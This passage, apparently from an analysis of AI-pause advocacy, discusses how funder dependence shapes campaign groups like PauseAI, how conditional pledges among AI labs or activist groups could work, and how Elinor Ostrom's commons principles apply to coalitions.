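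A group's ability to refuse a funder's demands depends more on how many funders it has than on how much money they give. Suppose a group spends $400,000 a year, of which $300,000 comes from one foundation, and the foundation wants it to stop holding protests. Refusing could cost the group three-quarters of its budget. If four foundations gave $75,000 each and one made the same demand, refusing would cost less than a fifth of the budget. Da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing", which would also make it easier for PauseAI to refuse such demands.

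In the 1920s the NAACP, the leading American civil-rights organisation, put much of its effort into stopping lynching and mob violence. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, was more interested in education and labour, and offered money for a legal campaign. In an influential case study, "The Price of Civil Rights" (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund used its money to move the NAACP's agenda from violence towards education, which she calls "movement capture". The legal campaign the fund preferred eventually led to the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, one of the movement's greatest victories. It is much harder to know what the NAACP would have achieved against lynching with the same money.

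Funders can also respond to a movement instead of leading it. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundations mostly began to support black American organisations after the protests had grown, and favoured professional organisations over the grassroots groups that had started the protests. The organisations that suited donors grew faster than the others without any foundation needing to issue an order.

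One reader of PauseAI's statement made a similar complaint about AI funding. The reader claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support PauseAI because the fund no longer paid for advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, and suspected that this had made PauseAI too anxious about offending funders. The reader cited no document, and PauseAI may have believed what it said about attacks on character. But when a group depends on a few donors, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is saying what it believes or trying not to offend its funders, and the suspicion itself can damage trust among groups.

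Another reader suggested that a funder could settle the dispute over the name. Holly Elmore would give the name "PauseAI US" to the international organisation, and the funder would help her start a new organisation with a more combative name. PauseAI's charter gives it no power to arrange that exchange, but a funder might be able to. The same funder could also use its money to make both organisations drop a demand it disliked.

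### Conditional commitments

Groups can avoid some of these problems by promising to act only if enough others do. Stop the AI Race planned rallies in March 2026 outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that each chief executive "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same", according to SFist.

The demand that each company commit to pause if every other company does the same could fail because "does the same" is ambiguous. If it means "pauses", each company waits for the others to stop first, so they can all keep their promise without anyone pausing. If it means "makes the same commitment", the last signature satisfies everyone's condition and the pause begins. To get the second result, the companies would need a common text that sets a start date, lists the companies covered and defines a pause, as well as someone to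 check compliance.

The three statements that the group cited as encouraging have different conditions, so all of them could be sincere and still never produce a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was open to a conditional pause. Dario Amodei said he would work something out if only he and Hassabis were in the race. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if a rival gets closer to human-level AI. SFist thought the demand unrealistic because Chinese companies would have to join as well.

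A conditional promise is also easy to make if the person making it expects somebody to refuse. It can still be useful, because each new signature leaves fewer companies that can blame their rivals.

Governments already make agreements that take effect only once enough parties join. The landmine treaty took effect only after 40 countries ratified it. A group of American states has agreed to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states hold a majority of all electors.

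### A pledge among campaign groups

Ten campaign groups could also use a conditional pledge for a joint campaign. In this example, the campaign succeeds if at least six groups take part. Success is worth 5 units to each of the ten, and each group that takes part gives up 3 units. A group that commits early and finds only two partners loses 3 units. With a conditional pledge it loses nothing, because no group has to act until six have signed.

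The organisers still have to choose the number. The table assumes each group has an 80 per cent chance of pledging, independently of the others.

| Pledges required | Chance of getting them | Effect on one group of refusing when the other nine have pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 97% | Gains 3, because the campaign goes ahead without it |
| 8 | 68% | Gains 3, because the campaign goes ahead without it |
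| 10 | 11% | Loses 2, because the campaign doesn't happen |

A low threshold is easy to reach but lets some groups free-ride. If all ten must sign, no group can free-ride, but one stubborn or disorganised group can block the agreement. The real chance of all ten signing is probably better than 11 per cent, since each group has more reason to sign when its signature is essential. Organisers could also require signatures from six named groups that the campaign can't do without and make joining optional for the others.

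A workable pledge would need several other things:

- An action that outsiders can see, such as bringing 100 people to a march on a given date. "Supporting" the march is too vague.
- A deadline, after which every group is free to make other plans.
- Someone all the groups trust to hold the pledges, and to keep them secret if the number falls short.
- A penalty for breaking the pledge. Each group could leave a deposit with a lawyer and get it back by turning up. In the example the deposit has to be worth more than 3, since that is what a group saves by staying at home.

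Small groups may not be able to afford a deposit, and a bad turnout isn't always the organiser's fault. A group could instead promise in advance to publish its attendance and let its partners judge the turnout for themselves.

Conditional pledges work less well for promises not to do something. Suppose five groups agree to avoid disruptive protests in the week before a vote, provided that all five sign. Even if all five keep their word, a sixth group can still block a road. The organisers could add the sixth group to the list, but a few people could then form a seventh.

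### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. Some had done so with neither private ownership nor state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight design principles common to the long-lasting arrangements. A 2010 review of 91 later studies, by Michael Cox and colleagues, found that the evidence mostly supported the principles.

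Her cases resemble a movement's shared reputation more than restraint itself. Stunts can use up public sympathy the way cattle use up a pasture, but when one person benefits from a pause, there is no less of it for others.

Groups can apply four of the principles to themselves fairly directly.

Groups can coordinate by making it clear who belongs. The Swiss village of Törbel let only its citizens use the communal pasture, and nobody could send more cows there than he could feed through the winter. A coalition can likewise publish a list of its members and what each has agreed to. If someone commits violence, journalists can then check whether he belonged to a member group.

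**Monitoring.** Törbel's officials could keep half of the fines they collected, so they had a reason to look for offenders. Campaign groups have no such officials, but they see each other's posts and attend each other's events. PauseAI's monthly targets are also a form of monitoring, though they measure a chapter's activity and reveal little about whether it is annoying other groups.

**Graduated penalties.** In Ostrom's cases, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, so that someone who made a mistake or had one bad season wasn't driven out. PauseAI's code of conduct for individuals works this way. It starts with an informal conversation and moves through warnings, conditions, removal from an event and suspension to a permanent ban. Penalties for chapters have fewer steps. PauseAI could add some between a call from the organising director and the loss of a licence, such as losing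 a grant for three months or having to get press statements approved for a period.

A coalition of independent groups could agree on a similar scale of penalties. A group that surprised its partners with a disruptive action might get a private complaint the first time, be excluded from the next joint event the second time, and lose its membership the third time. A group that used violence would lose its membership on the first offense.

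**Quick ways to settle disputes.** Farmers around Valencia in Spain take disputes over irrigation water to a court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, hears them in public and decides quickly. Two campaign groups could name a person they both trust and agree to accept that person's decision within a week. People most need an outsider when their complaint is about a senior leader. PauseAI's code says they must be able to take such a complaint to an independent contact, but still lists that contact as "to be confirmed".

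Ostrom also found that people followed rules better when they could help change them. A coalition can let its members vote on the rules. PauseAI's chapters can discuss the rules and give advice on them, but the executive team makes the final decision. PauseAI more easily meets Ostrom's principle that larger systems should be built from smaller ones, since its local groups belong to national chapters, which belong to the federation.

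The remaining principles depend on things that campaign groups don't control. Ostrom's villagers could keep strangers off the pasture, but a campaign group can't stop someone it has expelled from protesting outside the same office with the same slogan the next day. The villagers could also match each person's contribution to what he took, for example by making a farmer with more land do more work on the canals. Campaign groups can't make everyone who benefits from a pause contribute to it. The villages also needed governments to let them run their own affairs. PauseAI hopes to build chapters across Asia, but in China the authorities decide whether citizens may form an independent group.
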